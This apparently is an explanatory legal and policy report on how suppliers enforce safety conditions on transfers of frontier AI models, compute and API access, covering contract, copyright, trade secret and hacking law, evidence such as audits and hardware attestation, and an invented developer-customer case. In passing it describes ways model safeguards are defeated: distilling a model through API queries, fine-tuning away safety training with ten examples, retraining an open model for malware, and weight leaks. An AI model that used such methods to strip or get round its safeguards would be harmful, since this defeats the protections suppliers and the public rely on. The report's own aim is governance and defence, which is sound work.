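# Enforcing Safety Conditions on Transfers of Frontier AI Models, Compute and API Access

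## What is transferred, and what the supplier can still control afterwards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, mostly large language models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Few organisations can build one. The rest get the use of a model from its developer or a cloud company, or get computing power from the firms that own or make the chips. A model that helps a bank find security flaws in its own software can also help a criminal find them, so suppliers often attach safety conditions, such as limits on use, security standards and a ban on passing the access on. Enforcement concerns what the supplier, a court or a government can do when the recipient breaks these conditions after getting access.

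The supplier is the party that gives access, whether a model developer, an owner of computing power or a reseller. The recipient receives access and accepts the conditions. A transfer is any grant of access by sale, lease, licence or loan.

How much a supplier can do about a breach depends first on what the recipient physically holds. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model answers. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, change it and copy it again. The supplier still has its own copy, so nothing goes missing that would alert it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing AI systems on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and argues that more open systems are easier for outsiders to study and harder for anyone to control. The scale is based on releases from 2018 to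 2022 and covers only models. When computing power is included, five forms of transfer cover most of what suppliers grant today.

### The forms of transfer

With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on machines that the supplier runs, and the recipient's software sends requests over a network and gets answers back. For example, Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, which gives customers access to its Claude models through their accounts with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Because Anthropic processes the requests and stores prompts and outputs, it can look for misuse, cap the volume of use, refuse a request or close an account. It can also agree to a customer's request for "zero data retention", which leaves it much less to examine if it later suspects misuse.

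Outputs are the weak point of API access because the supplier cannot recover them once they are sent. In 2025 OpenAI stated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have run automated queries on OpenAI's models on a large scale to "distil" them, that is, to train its own model on the answers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, point out that the allegation concerned abuse of the API, not illegal access. Closing the accounts would have stopped further queries but would not have affected a model already trained on the earlier answers.

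A compute lease gives the recipient time on processors in someone else's data centre, where it runs its own software. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude Platform on AWS on Amazon's infrastructure. The owner knows who pays, how many processors they use and for how long. It usually knows little about the content of the work, because contract terms and often encryption prevent it from looking. The owner can turn the machines off, but a recipient that has already trained a model and copied the weights elsewhere loses only the use of the machines.

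In a hosted deployment, the model runs on a third party's machines or the recipient's own, under a contract that does not let the recipient freely copy the weights. (Solaiman uses "hosted" for models that developers keep on their own servers.) Much of the supplier's control depends on who operates the machines. AWS, for example, runs models for its customers, including Claude models, through Amazon Bedrock. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, AWS manages the infrastructure and Anthropic's staff have no access to it. Bedrock sets the access criteria for each model, and its rules govern the data. AWS compares Bedrock with a service that Anthropic operates, where Anthropic manages usage quotas and processes customers' data together with AWS. On Bedrock, AWS does both alone.

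A Bedrock customer can raise its quota to 5 million input tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one) without further approval from Anthropic, which implies that Anthropic must approve larger quotas. The activity logs go to AWS's logging tools, and Anthropic only recommends that customers keep them for at least 30 days. A developer that suspected a breach under this arrangement would probably have to ask the customer for the logs and the cloud provider to cut off access.

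Anthropic had even less control over Claude Gov, the models it offers to national security users. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had access to them through partner platforms from March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took it as undisputed that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used the model. A monitor in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it.

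Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a strong incentive to argue this, since the department was treating it as a security risk. The claim is solid, however, because the government later backed away from the theory it had relied on, that Anthropic kept a back door. The courts have split on the wider dispute. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 25 September 2026, and that the department has stopped using the company's products.

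OpenAI sold to the same customer under a different design. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI argues that its limits are more enforceable because its models stay in the cloud, its own safety systems keep running and security-cleared OpenAI staff remain involved. It also claims that it can verify compliance independently, partly by running and updating classifiers, programs that flag suspect requests or answers. OpenAI is defending its own contract, and classifiers help only with the misuse they detect. Still, its reasoning fits the facts about Claude Gov. A cloud deployment is close to API access if the supplier operates the safety layer, but close to handing over the weights if the supplier operates nothing.

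A chip sale transfers hardware outright, as when Nvidia sells data-centre processors to a cloud company. An ordinary chip runs without its maker's permission, so after the sale the seller can do little more than refuse the next order, stop support or withhold software updates. But the chip is a physical object in one place, so a court officer can in principle seize it.

The last form is a full copy of the weights. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download; a supplier can also give a copy to one named customer under contract. Solaiman considered such restricted downloads a useful barrier but an unreliable technical control, because recipients can share their logins or send the files to others. Two leaks support her doubts about reliability. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first opened it to users on hosted servers.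 In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into them. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, ranked permission to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access to give an outside evaluator. They also describe WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023, whose maker claimed to have retrained the openly available model GPT-J on data about malicious software. Large models need more hardware than most people own, so whoever controls computing power has some control over weights even after the developer has lost it.

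| What the recipient holds | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can switch off | What the supplier cannot get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access: an account, access keys, saved outputs | Requests and outputs, unless it has agreed not to keep them | The account, or a single request | Outputs, and any model trained on them |
| Compute lease: time on rented processors | Customer, payment, machines and hours; seldom the content | The machines | Finished work, including weights copied elsewhere |
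| Hosted deployment: use of a model on a host's or its own machines | Anything from live requests to nothing, depending on who runs the safeguards | Anything from live requests to future versions only, often through the host | Outputs, and the weights if someone copies them |
| Chip sale: the hardware | Very little after delivery | Support, updates and future orders | Work already done; the chips too, unless a court or state seizes them |
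| Full copy of the weights: the model itself | Nothing beyond what the recipient reports | Support and future versions | Any copy that the recipient conceals or has passed on |

### The usual safety conditions

Many transfer conditions require recipients to keep safety promises that developers have made about their own conduct. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies that twelve companies had published by March 2025. Eleven include measures to secure model weights, and eleven include safeguards on deployment. The dangers the policies name most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A recipient with lax security can defeat these protections regardless of what the developer has promised.

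Limits on use are the most familiar condition. They guard against recipients who want to do harm and recipients who trust the model with tasks it cannot do safely. Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare largely for the second reason, because it believed that Claude could not yet do this reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Drafters need to know which reason a limit rests on, because better technology may resolve concerns about reliability without making a malicious recipient any safer to supply.

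A security standard for the weights is meant to prevent theft by criminals, rival companies or states. It may require encryption, vetted staff or machines without an internet connection. For API access, the same condition protects the access keys, since a thief with a valid key looks like the customer to the supplier.

Testing duties deal with changes to a model after it leaves the supplier. Further training or new software tools can weaken the model's safeguards or give it abilities that nobody has examined. Nine of the policies in METR's comparison specify when or how often the developer must test its own models, and a recipient who modifies a model has the same reason to test it.

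Duties to report incidents give the supplier more time to respond. A stolen key or a newly found way around the safeguards may threaten every other customer of the same model, and when the supplier has transferred the weights, the recipient's report may be its only warning. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours of discovery. Their list of contract terms also includes notice of security breaches, destruction of data and an expiry date for access. They wrote the list for outside evaluators of closed models, a narrower group than commercial customers, but little in it is specific to evaluation.

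A ban on onward transfer is meant to keep the model from people who have agreed to no conditions and whom the supplier has never checked. The LLaMA leak is the standard example of this risk. Suppliers commonly also ban using the model's outputs to train a competing model. This protects the supplier's business at least as much as the public, but it also has a safety purpose, because a distilled copy may keep dangerous abilities without the safeguards and be held by someone with no obligations to the supplier.

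### Legal responses to a breach

Damages are money meant to put the injured party as nearly as possible in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. Specific performance is an order to carry out the promise, for instance to delete every copy and let an auditor check. Courts in England and the United States generally grant specific performance only where money would be a poor substitute.

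Termination ends a contract from that point on. If a supplier terminates in June, the recipient loses its right to use the model, but the supplier keeps the fees for the spring and can still claim for a breach in March. Rescission treats the contract as though the parties had never made it, so each gives back what it received. The typical ground is a flaw in how the contract was made, such as a recipient's lie about its ownership, although some American courts also use the word for undoing a contract after a serious breach. Rescission works poorly for model weights because a recipient can return the disk and keep a copy of the model.

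Three kinds of enforcer can act on a breach. A supplier can close an account within minutes without anyone's permission, but it can only cut off access to systems it still operates, and it may itself owe damages if it had no right to cut the customer off. A court, or an arbitrator (a private judge whom the parties have agreed to obey), can award money and order people to act. Both take longer, and an arbitrator has no power over a stranger who obtains a leaked copy. Whether a court can help against that stranger depends partly on whether the law treats model weights as property. A state can fine, seize goods, withdraw a licence or prosecute, including against people who never signed anything. However, it decides for its own reasons whether to act, and it may itself be the recipient of the transfer.

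### An invented case

Suppose Northmere, a model developer, supplies one model to Calder, an engineering company, in three forms. Calder's office staff use it through the API. A team that handles clients' confidential designs uses a hosted deployment in a cloud company's data centre. Calder's research group wants to modify the model, so it has a full copy of the weights on its own machines.

One contract covers all three forms and sets three safety conditions. Under the security standard, Calder may keep weights and access keys only on machines it has listed for Northmere, and only named employees may use them. Calder may not pass the model, or access to it, to anyone else. It must report any security incident to Northmere within 72 hours of discovering it.

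On Monday, Calder discovers that one of its managers gave a subcontractor access two weeks earlier, on an unlisted machine. It tells Northmere on Friday. Calder has broken all three conditions, and Northmere's options depend on what kind of access the subcontractor had. If it was an API key, Northmere may have noticed the unfamiliar traffic before Calder discovered the problem, and it can cancel the key within the hour, but it can't recover the outputs. If it was a login to the hosted deployment, Northmere has to ask the cloud company for the logs. If the subcontractor had the weights, Northmere knows only what Calder tells it on Friday. Even if the subcontractor deletes its copy in good faith, it can't prove that it never made a second one.

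## What legal right the supplier can enforce

A court will act only if Northmere can identify a legal right that Calder or the subcontractor has violated. That right may come from copyright, trade secret law, contract, statutes against unauthorised computer use, or the supplier's ownership of the machines. A supplier can enforce copyright against anyone, including people it has never dealt with, but it can enforce a contract only against those who agreed to it.

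Most developers rely on their terms of use. Henderson and Lemley (2025) make the fullest case against doing so in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They argue that developers probably have no copyright in their weights or outputs, so a licence of either may grant no rights. Federal copyright law can then defeat the contract claim too, and third parties who obtain the model never agreed to any terms. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms. Their argument concerns American law, and much of it concerns terms that a company posts for the general public.

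### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would be the supplier's best legal claim against a stranger with a leaked model. It binds anyone who copies, and the owner can seek damages and an injunction without proving any agreement.

American copyright requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office refused protection for material whose expression a machine determines, and compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to model weights, because engineers choose the data and the training method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The statute also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

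Compiled software seems to contradict this, because copying it infringes copyright even though people can't read its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights aren't a translation of anyone's writing. Their answer is good but not conclusive, since a judge could still find authorship in the many choices that go into training a model.

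The fallback arguments are weaker. A developer could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data, but most of that data belongs to other people, and automated scraping involves little creativity. The software that runs the model probably qualifies for copyright, but a recipient can usually replace it with another program that reads the same weights.

Copyright is unlikely to protect model weights, though there is still no settled precedent, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026). The paper adds that open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, and that their permissive structure conflicts with limits on use. Developers therefore write their own licences for open weights. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), the field still disagrees about whether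 standard open-source terms can govern weights. After the LLaMA weights leaked, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted them, but gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

Several recent copyright cases concern whether a model's weights contain copies of the works in its training data. A finding that they do gives rights to songwriters and photographers, but does not establish that the developer owns the weights. A Munich court held in late 2025 that song lyrics in the parameters of OpenAI's models count as copies, though the ruling was not yet final (The Decoder, *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*). The same court took a similar view of memorised music on 31 July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). In England, *Getty v Stability AI* raised the question of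 whether weights can be an "infringing copy" (Carpmaels, *Getty v Stability AI*, 2026). The American statute does not settle whether weights contain copies, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) shows.

In theory, a developer could exploit such a finding by training its model to memorise text the developer owns, then claiming copyright in that part of the weights. Henderson and Lemley doubted that any developer would try this. The developer would have to argue that its model stores training text, which it denies when authors sue it. In Munich, for example, OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data.

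### Promises and conditions

Even if a court found copyright in weights, many breaches of a licence would not infringe that copyright. A licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. A condition limits that permission, so a recipient who ignores it is copying without permission and infringes. A promise, which lawyers call a covenant, is a duty that the recipient accepts alongside the permission. Breaking it leaves the permission in place, so the supplier has only a claim for breach of contract.

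Two American appeals court decisions show when breaking a licence term infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a programmer had given away model-railway software under an open-source licence that required anyone redistributing it to credit the authors and mark any changes. A company used the files without doing so. The court held that these terms were "enforceable copyright conditions", which allowed the programmer to sue for infringement. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned the online game World of Warcraft, whose terms prohibited bots (programs that play automatically). The court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term has a "nexus" to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Playing with a bot did not copy the game in any way that the licence forbade, so the ban was only a promise, and breaking it did not infringe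 copyright.

On this test, most safety conditions are promises because they do not concern copying. Examples include a ban on using a model for cyberattacks and a duty to test or to report incidents. A limit on where the recipient may keep copies of the weights does concern copying, as does a ban on giving copies to others. The distinction matters because contract damages compensate the supplier for losses it can prove, and the losses from a misused model fall mostly on other people.

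A drafter can make a term more likely to count as a condition by wording it as a limit on what the licence permits. "This licence permits copies only on the listed machines" reads as a condition, while "the recipient agrees to keep all copies on the listed machines" reads as a promise. But wording can't turn a reporting duty into a limit on copying or create copyright where none exists.

### When copyright law defeats the contract

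A supplier without copyright can still enforce its contract, if it has one. American courts generally hold users to online terms that the site displayed conspicuously, and enforcement is more likely if the user clicked "I agree". But there may be no agreement if someone else hosts an open model. For example, Henderson and Lemley found a copy of Stable Diffusion on a page that showed no terms.

Pre-emption can also prevent a supplier from enforcing its contract. Contract law in the United States is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can do so even where the material does not qualify for copyright, because Congress deliberately left facts, ideas and unoriginal works free for anyone to use. A developer with no copyright in its model's outputs may therefore find that a court also strikes down a contract meant to give it equivalent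 protection.

How likely copyright law is to block the supplier's contract claim depends on the court. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract claim requires an agreement, which copyright infringement does not, so contract claims almost always survive. The appeals court in New York disagrees. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), a song lyrics website complained that Google had displayed its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim as an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley think a developer that forbids customers to train competing models on its outputs is in almost exactly the same position as Genius.

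A second kind of pre-emption bars a contract claim that obstructs the purposes of copyright law, even if the contractual right is not equivalent to a copyright. Judge William Alsup applied it in May 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, when the company behind the social network X tried to stop a firm from scraping public posts that belonged to X's users. He held that X was using its terms to create a private copyright system. Enforcing them would have removed the defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, and restricted material that Congress had left open.

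Safety conditions are less exposed to legal challenge than bans on competition. A rule against impersonating people or writing malicious software protects privacy or public safety, and the copying involved is incidental. Judge Alsup accepted that his reasoning does not extend to privacy laws. Henderson and Lemley think highly specific terms that have little to do with copying are the most likely to survive, but that even these would face a serious challenge. Bans on training competing models may also conflict with antitrust law, so a supplier has good reason to keep them separate from its safety conditions.

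The closer a term is to a ban on copying, the more likely its breach is to count as infringement under *MDY*, but the more likely a contract claim is to be pre-empted. A ban on making extra copies of the weights is a good candidate for an infringement claim if the weights are protected by copyright. If they aren't, that ban is the part of the contract a court is most likely to strike down.

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley's pre-emption objection is that a contract negotiated between two firms differs from a website's terms for the public. Judge Alsup expressly distinguished "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", and many transfers of frontier models to large customers fit that description. The reply is weaker in New York, where the federal appeals court held a contract claim between two companies pre-empted in *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering*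 (2019). A promise to pay for use helps, since even strict courts have tended to let such promises stand. Pre-emption is an American doctrine, so a contract under English law does not face this objection.

The most important later test is Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, filed in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic scraped users' posts to train Claude in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims. Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not Preempted By Federal Copyright Act* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California rejected this argument on 30 March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. She held that the limits on commercial scraping went beyond anything in copyright law.

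A further ruling in September 2026 let the claims for breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition proceed, according to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026). (The article attributes the ruling to a federal court, which seems inconsistent with the case's return to state court in March.) Both rulings came before any trial, so Anthropic may still win. Still, they favour anyone who wants to enforce usage terms, including Anthropic. If Anthropic's argument had succeeded, its own customers could have used it against Anthropic. Henderson and Lemley had predicted that developers would be reluctant to sue because they too depend on scraped data. No court appears to have awarded a developer damages or an injunction under its usage terms since then.

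### Strangers and trade secrets

Even a valid, enforceable contract binds only the recipient. If the recipient posts the model's outputs online, a competitor can train on them without having agreed to the contract. Someone who downloads the weights from a site that has dropped the original terms has not agreed to it either. The supplier can sue the recipient, who may be an individual or a small business with little money.

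One partial remedy is a claim for interference with contract, which a supplier can bring against an outsider who knowingly helps cause a breach. Reddit's interference claim against Anthropic survived in September partly because Anthropic had allegedly continued scraping after Reddit told it to stop. A supplier that discovers an outsider using its model should notify the outsider in writing at once, because the case may depend on what the outsider knew.

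Trade secret law protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It binds people who promised confidentiality, and also anyone who knows, or should know, that the secret reached them through theft or a breach of confidence. The owner can seek damages and an injunction. Trade secret law is the main answer to the doubts about copyright, because information can be a trade secret without having an author. Henderson and Lemley accept that trade secret law has escaped pre-emption. Their objections are mostly about material that a company makes public, whereas weights that a supplier gives to one customer under a confidentiality agreement can remain secret.

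Trade secret law protects weights only while they remain secret. Once they have circulated openly online, a later downloader can argue that there is nothing left to protect. The law also permits reverse engineering (working out how a product operates by studying it), so it may allow a competitor to reconstruct part of a model by querying the API. The supplier would then have to rely on a contract term that bans reverse engineering, and American courts disagree about whether such terms are valid. Customers who use a model only through an API never receive the weights, so they do not misappropriate them by breaking a limit on use.

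### Control of computers

The main American statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who enter a computer without permission or "exceed authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access exceeds it by entering a part of the system that is off limits to them, not by using their access for a forbidden purpose. This ended a reading, followed by many courts for years, that covered anyone who broke a website's rules. A paying customer who uses a valid key for a banned purpose is therefore not liable under the Act, though someone who gets past a login may be.

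Some scholars argue that the statute could cover people who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Henderson and Lemley call this a stretch, because the person has only asked questions until the model answered one. They think it is just as much of a stretch to apply the statute to a recipient who retrains downloaded weights to remove the safeguards, because the developer had already handed over the whole model.

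The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, has a similar gap. The Copyright Office took the view in 2024 that getting around a model's safeguards does not break such a lock. In December 2025 a New York court held that a crawler does not break one by ignoring robots.txt, a file that states which pages of a website automated programs may visit (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). OpenAI was the defendant, but the same reasoning works against a supplier, because a written restriction gives it no claim under these statutes unless a technical barrier backs it up.

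Whoever owns the machines has less need of these statutes, because an owner can refuse to run a request from anyone, customer or not. The owner doesn't need to hold copyright in the model or prove a loss. Henderson and Lemley concede that terms for closed models are more enforceable in practice for this reason. The owner must still honour its own contract with the customer, and in rare cases a court may order it to keep providing access. For example, a court barred LinkedIn for a time from blocking a firm that scraped its members' public profiles. Blocking access to an API that requires an account is much easier to defend than blocking access to a public web page.

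Ownership is less useful for claiming money afterwards. In California, a claim of trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property) requires harm to the machine itself. X Corp. met this requirement in November 2024 by alleging that scraping had caused server failures. Reddit's trespass claim against Anthropic failed in September 2026, but the judge allowed Reddit to amend it. A chip seller no longer owns the hardware, so it has to rely on the sales contract.

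### Whether private terms should do this work

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. Statutes bind everyone and go through a political process, whereas a company writes its terms to suit itself and will probably enforce its ban on competition before its ban on disinformation. Vague terms can also deter honest researchers who test models for flaws, without stopping people who intend harm. California, by contrast, uses licences to enforce its rules on labelling AI-generated content. It requires developers to include the labelling duty in their licences and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the recipient has disabled the labels.

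Their preference makes most sense for open weights, where no contract can bind every user. Some uses are already crimes, and in 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued website owners who had used open models to make non-consensual intimate images. Contracts with a named customer have advantages over legislation. The parties can tailor a security standard to one data centre and change it a month later, and they can restrict hateful speech that the US Constitution might prevent a legislature from banning.

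### What Northmere can claim

Northmere has a contract claim against Calder for all three breaches, whichever form of access the manager passed on. Both firms signed the contract, so Calder clearly agreed to it. The duty to report within 72 hours does not resemble a right under copyright, so copyright law is unlikely to pre-empt it, but Northmere may struggle to prove what the extra day cost. The ban on onward transfer is more valuable but, where it covers copies of the weights, more vulnerable to pre-emption. That risk is lower if the contract frames the ban as a duty of confidence as well as a limit on copying, because copyright infringement does not involve a breach of confidence.

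The subcontractor signed nothing with Northmere. If the subcontractor received an API key, Northmere's surest right is control of its own servers, so it can reject the key regardless of what the subcontractor believed. A claim under the hacking statute is doubtful for the first two weeks, because the key worked and came from Calder's manager. The claim becomes much stronger if Northmere cancels the key and the subcontractor finds another way in. Northmere probably has no copyright in the outputs the subcontractor saved.

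If the subcontractor used a login to the hosted deployment, the cloud company owns the machines and has the right to refuse service. Northmere can require it to cut off access only if their contract provides for that. Trade secret law gives Northmere little additional help, because the subcontractor used the model without obtaining the weights.

If the subcontractor has the weights, Northmere does not control the machines that hold them, and the hacking statute is unlikely to help because nobody broke into anything. Northmere's main claim is then under trade secret law, and it depends on whether the subcontractor knew, or should have known, that Calder had no right to share the files. A warning letter from Northmere would remove any doubt about that from the day it arrived. Northmere can add a copyright claim in case a court accepts that weights have an author. If the court does, the listed-machines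 clause determines whether Calder infringed by copying the weights to an unlisted machine. Calder did if the clause limits the licence, but if the clause is only a promise, Northmere can claim only contract damages for that breach.

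## Writing a condition whose breach can be detected and proved

Northmere's rights against Calder are of little use if it can't show what Calder did. The person who decides a dispute between them may not know either company and may know little about AI. A good condition lets that person decide whether it was breached by comparing its wording with a few documents. "Keep the weights secure" doesn't allow this because security is a matter of degree, and two honest experts could disagree about whether Calder's was good enough. Elon Musk's phrase "harm humanity" would be a worse trigger, because no document could settle whether it had happened.

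### Where precision matters most

Precise terms take time to negotiate and money to monitor, so a drafter has to choose where to spend the effort. Hurel and colleagues offer a tool for this in their RUSI paper, a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. They rate a risk "high" if the access is the main route to the harm, "medium" if it makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" if its contribution is indirect. These are their ratings for the kinds of access and risk that matter most in a transfer:

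| What the outsider can do | Steal the model | Get round its safeguards | Expose it by accident | Lose credentials to a thief | Keep access after permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Read the weights | High | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Change the weights | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Reach the servers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

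An API customer can only send queries, so its contract should be most careful about attempts to bypass the safeguards. A customer with a full copy can read and change the weights, so the location of every copy matters at least as much. Hurel and colleagues consider access to the servers the hardest kind to detect and revoke. A hosted deployment therefore needs credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts when the work ends, both of which their paper recommends.

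The ratings in the matrix are indicative and apply to outside evaluators, who usually need access for one project. A commercial customer may have hundreds of users and stay for years, so stolen credentials and forgotten accounts probably matter more for Calder than the ratings suggest.

### Three rewrites

Suppose Northmere's first draft had only three short conditions: keep the weights secure, do not misuse the model, and report serious incidents. Suppose its lawyers then rewrote each one.

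**"Calder shall keep the weights secure."** The lawyers replaced this with:

> This licence permits copies of the weights only on the machines in Schedule 1, and only the employees named there may open them. Within five working days after each month ends, Calder shall send Northmere a list of every copy, its location and everyone who opened it. If Calder finds a copy on any other machine, it shall disconnect that machine within four hours.

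A single copy on an unlisted machine is now a breach. To prove it, Northmere needs the schedule and evidence that a copy is elsewhere, such as a transfer log or the email that sent the files. It doesn't have to prove that Calder's security was poor or that anyone stole anything. A late monthly list is also a breach, which Northmere can prove from its own inbox.

**"Calder shall not misuse the model."** "Misuse" could mean anything from writing malware to drafting a rude letter, so the lawyers dealt with one danger at a time. For cyberattacks they wrote:

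> Calder may use the model to find or exploit security flaws only in systems that it owns, or whose owner gave written permission before the work began. Calder shall send Northmere that permission within two working days of a request.

OpenAI draws a similar line in Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, by limiting members to systems that they "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". Nobody then has to prove what an employee intended. If the logs show Calder's account probing a hospital's server, Calder is in breach unless it has a permission dated before the probe. If Calder holds a full copy of the weights, Northmere has no such logs and would need the hospital's records or an inspection of Calder's machines. The clause doesn't cover fraud or biological weapons, which need their own clauses.

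**"Calder shall promptly report serious incidents."** "Promptly" and "serious" both invite argument. The new text was:

> Calder shall notify Northmere within 72 hours after any manager or member of its security team first has reason to believe that someone not named in Schedule 1 has used the model, that a copy of the weights has been on an unlisted machine, or that an outsider has obtained an access key. Calder shall report what it knows by then and send the rest within ten working days.

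Timestamps on Calder's messages and security tickets, compared with the time of its notice, prove the breach. The most likely dispute is over whose knowledge starts the reporting period. In the invented case, Calder discovered on a Monday that a manager had given the subcontractor access two weeks earlier. The manager knew from the start, so under this wording the report was already 11 days overdue that Monday. If only the security team's knowledge counted, Friday's report would be about a day late. Calder can fairly object that a company can't report what one manager hides from it. A reasonable compromise is to disregard the knowledge of whoever caused the incident.

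A threshold can be measurable but based on the wrong quantity. Suppose Calder had to retest the model's safety only after a modification that used a large amount of computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Calder could remove the safeguards without coming near the threshold. A better trigger is any change to the weights. The evidence would be a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. If the hash of the model Calder is running doesn't match the one in its last test report, Calder is running an untested version.

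### Sources of evidence

Most evidence of a breach comes from six sources. Their value depends heavily on the form of transfer.

| Source | API access | Hosted deployment | Full copy of the weights | Cost in privacy and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Who opened the account, but not always who is using it | The same, if the host shares the results | Who received the copy, but not who has it now | The supplier or its agent holds personal details of staff |
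| Usage logs | Requests, answers and times | The same, but often in the host's or recipient's hands | Only what the recipient records and hands over | High: logs may contain designs, code and clients' data |
| Audit | Who holds the keys and what happened to the outputs | Also the settings and the host's records | Machines and copies found on the day | High: an outsider inspects the recipient's systems |
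| Officer's certificate | That a named person vouches for compliance | The same | The same, and often the only regular evidence | Low |
| Hardware attestation | Little about the recipient, since the supplier runs the machines | Whether the agreed software and safeguards are running | What the listed machines run, but nothing about others | Moderate: it reveals details of software and hardware |
| Identifying marks | Sometimes that a text came from the model | The same, and the source of any copied weights | Whose copy leaked, if the mark survives | Low for weights, higher for outputs that become traceable |

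An officer's certificate is a statement, signed perhaps every quarter, that the company has complied. It is weak evidence of compliance because the officer may be mistaken or lying. It is mainly useful if Northmere later discovers that the statement was false. A false certificate is a breach in its own right, and if the officer knew it was false, Northmere may also have a claim for fraud. Having to sign also gives someone senior at Calder a reason to check that the company has complied.

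An audit is stronger, but it records only what the auditor finds on the day, and a recipient with a week's warning can delete files. The contract should therefore allow some visits at short notice and require Calder to keep access records between visits. It should also specify who pays for the audit. The supplier commonly pays unless the audit finds a breach.

Hardware attestation is a chip's signed statement of what it is running. The maker puts a secret key in the chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with that key. The supplier then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. If Calder removed the safety software from a hosted deployment, the hash would change. Northmere could require a valid statement from every listed machine each day and treat two days without one as a breach unless Calder reports a fault.

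Attestation cannot reveal a second copy on a machine that never reports, such as the subcontractor's in the invented case. One answer is to send the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a chip that has proved it is running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights in a sealed area that the machine's operator can't read. Hurel and colleagues list such sealed areas among their controls against theft. Calder would then have the files but little ability to copy a usable model. Gomes also wants chips to log training runs, and wants limits on computing power for work that no chip has attested. He accepts that older hardware and civil liberties remain problems for such a system.

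To identify a leaked copy, a supplier can mark each recipient's weights with a different set of changes, too small to affect the answers noticeably. If a model turns up on a file-sharing site, the supplier compares it with its records, though further training may blur the mark. Even if the leaked copy clearly matches the one Northmere supplied to Calder, a thief or a Northmere employee who handled the file before delivery could have leaked it. The contract should therefore make Calder responsible for any copy with its mark unless it can show that the leak happened elsewhere. Northmere should also deposit a record of the mark with a third party before delivery, so that Calder can't claim that Northmere invented the match afterwards.

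### Vetted access in practice

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners and admitted more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each had to meet security requirements before getting access, but does not list the requirements.

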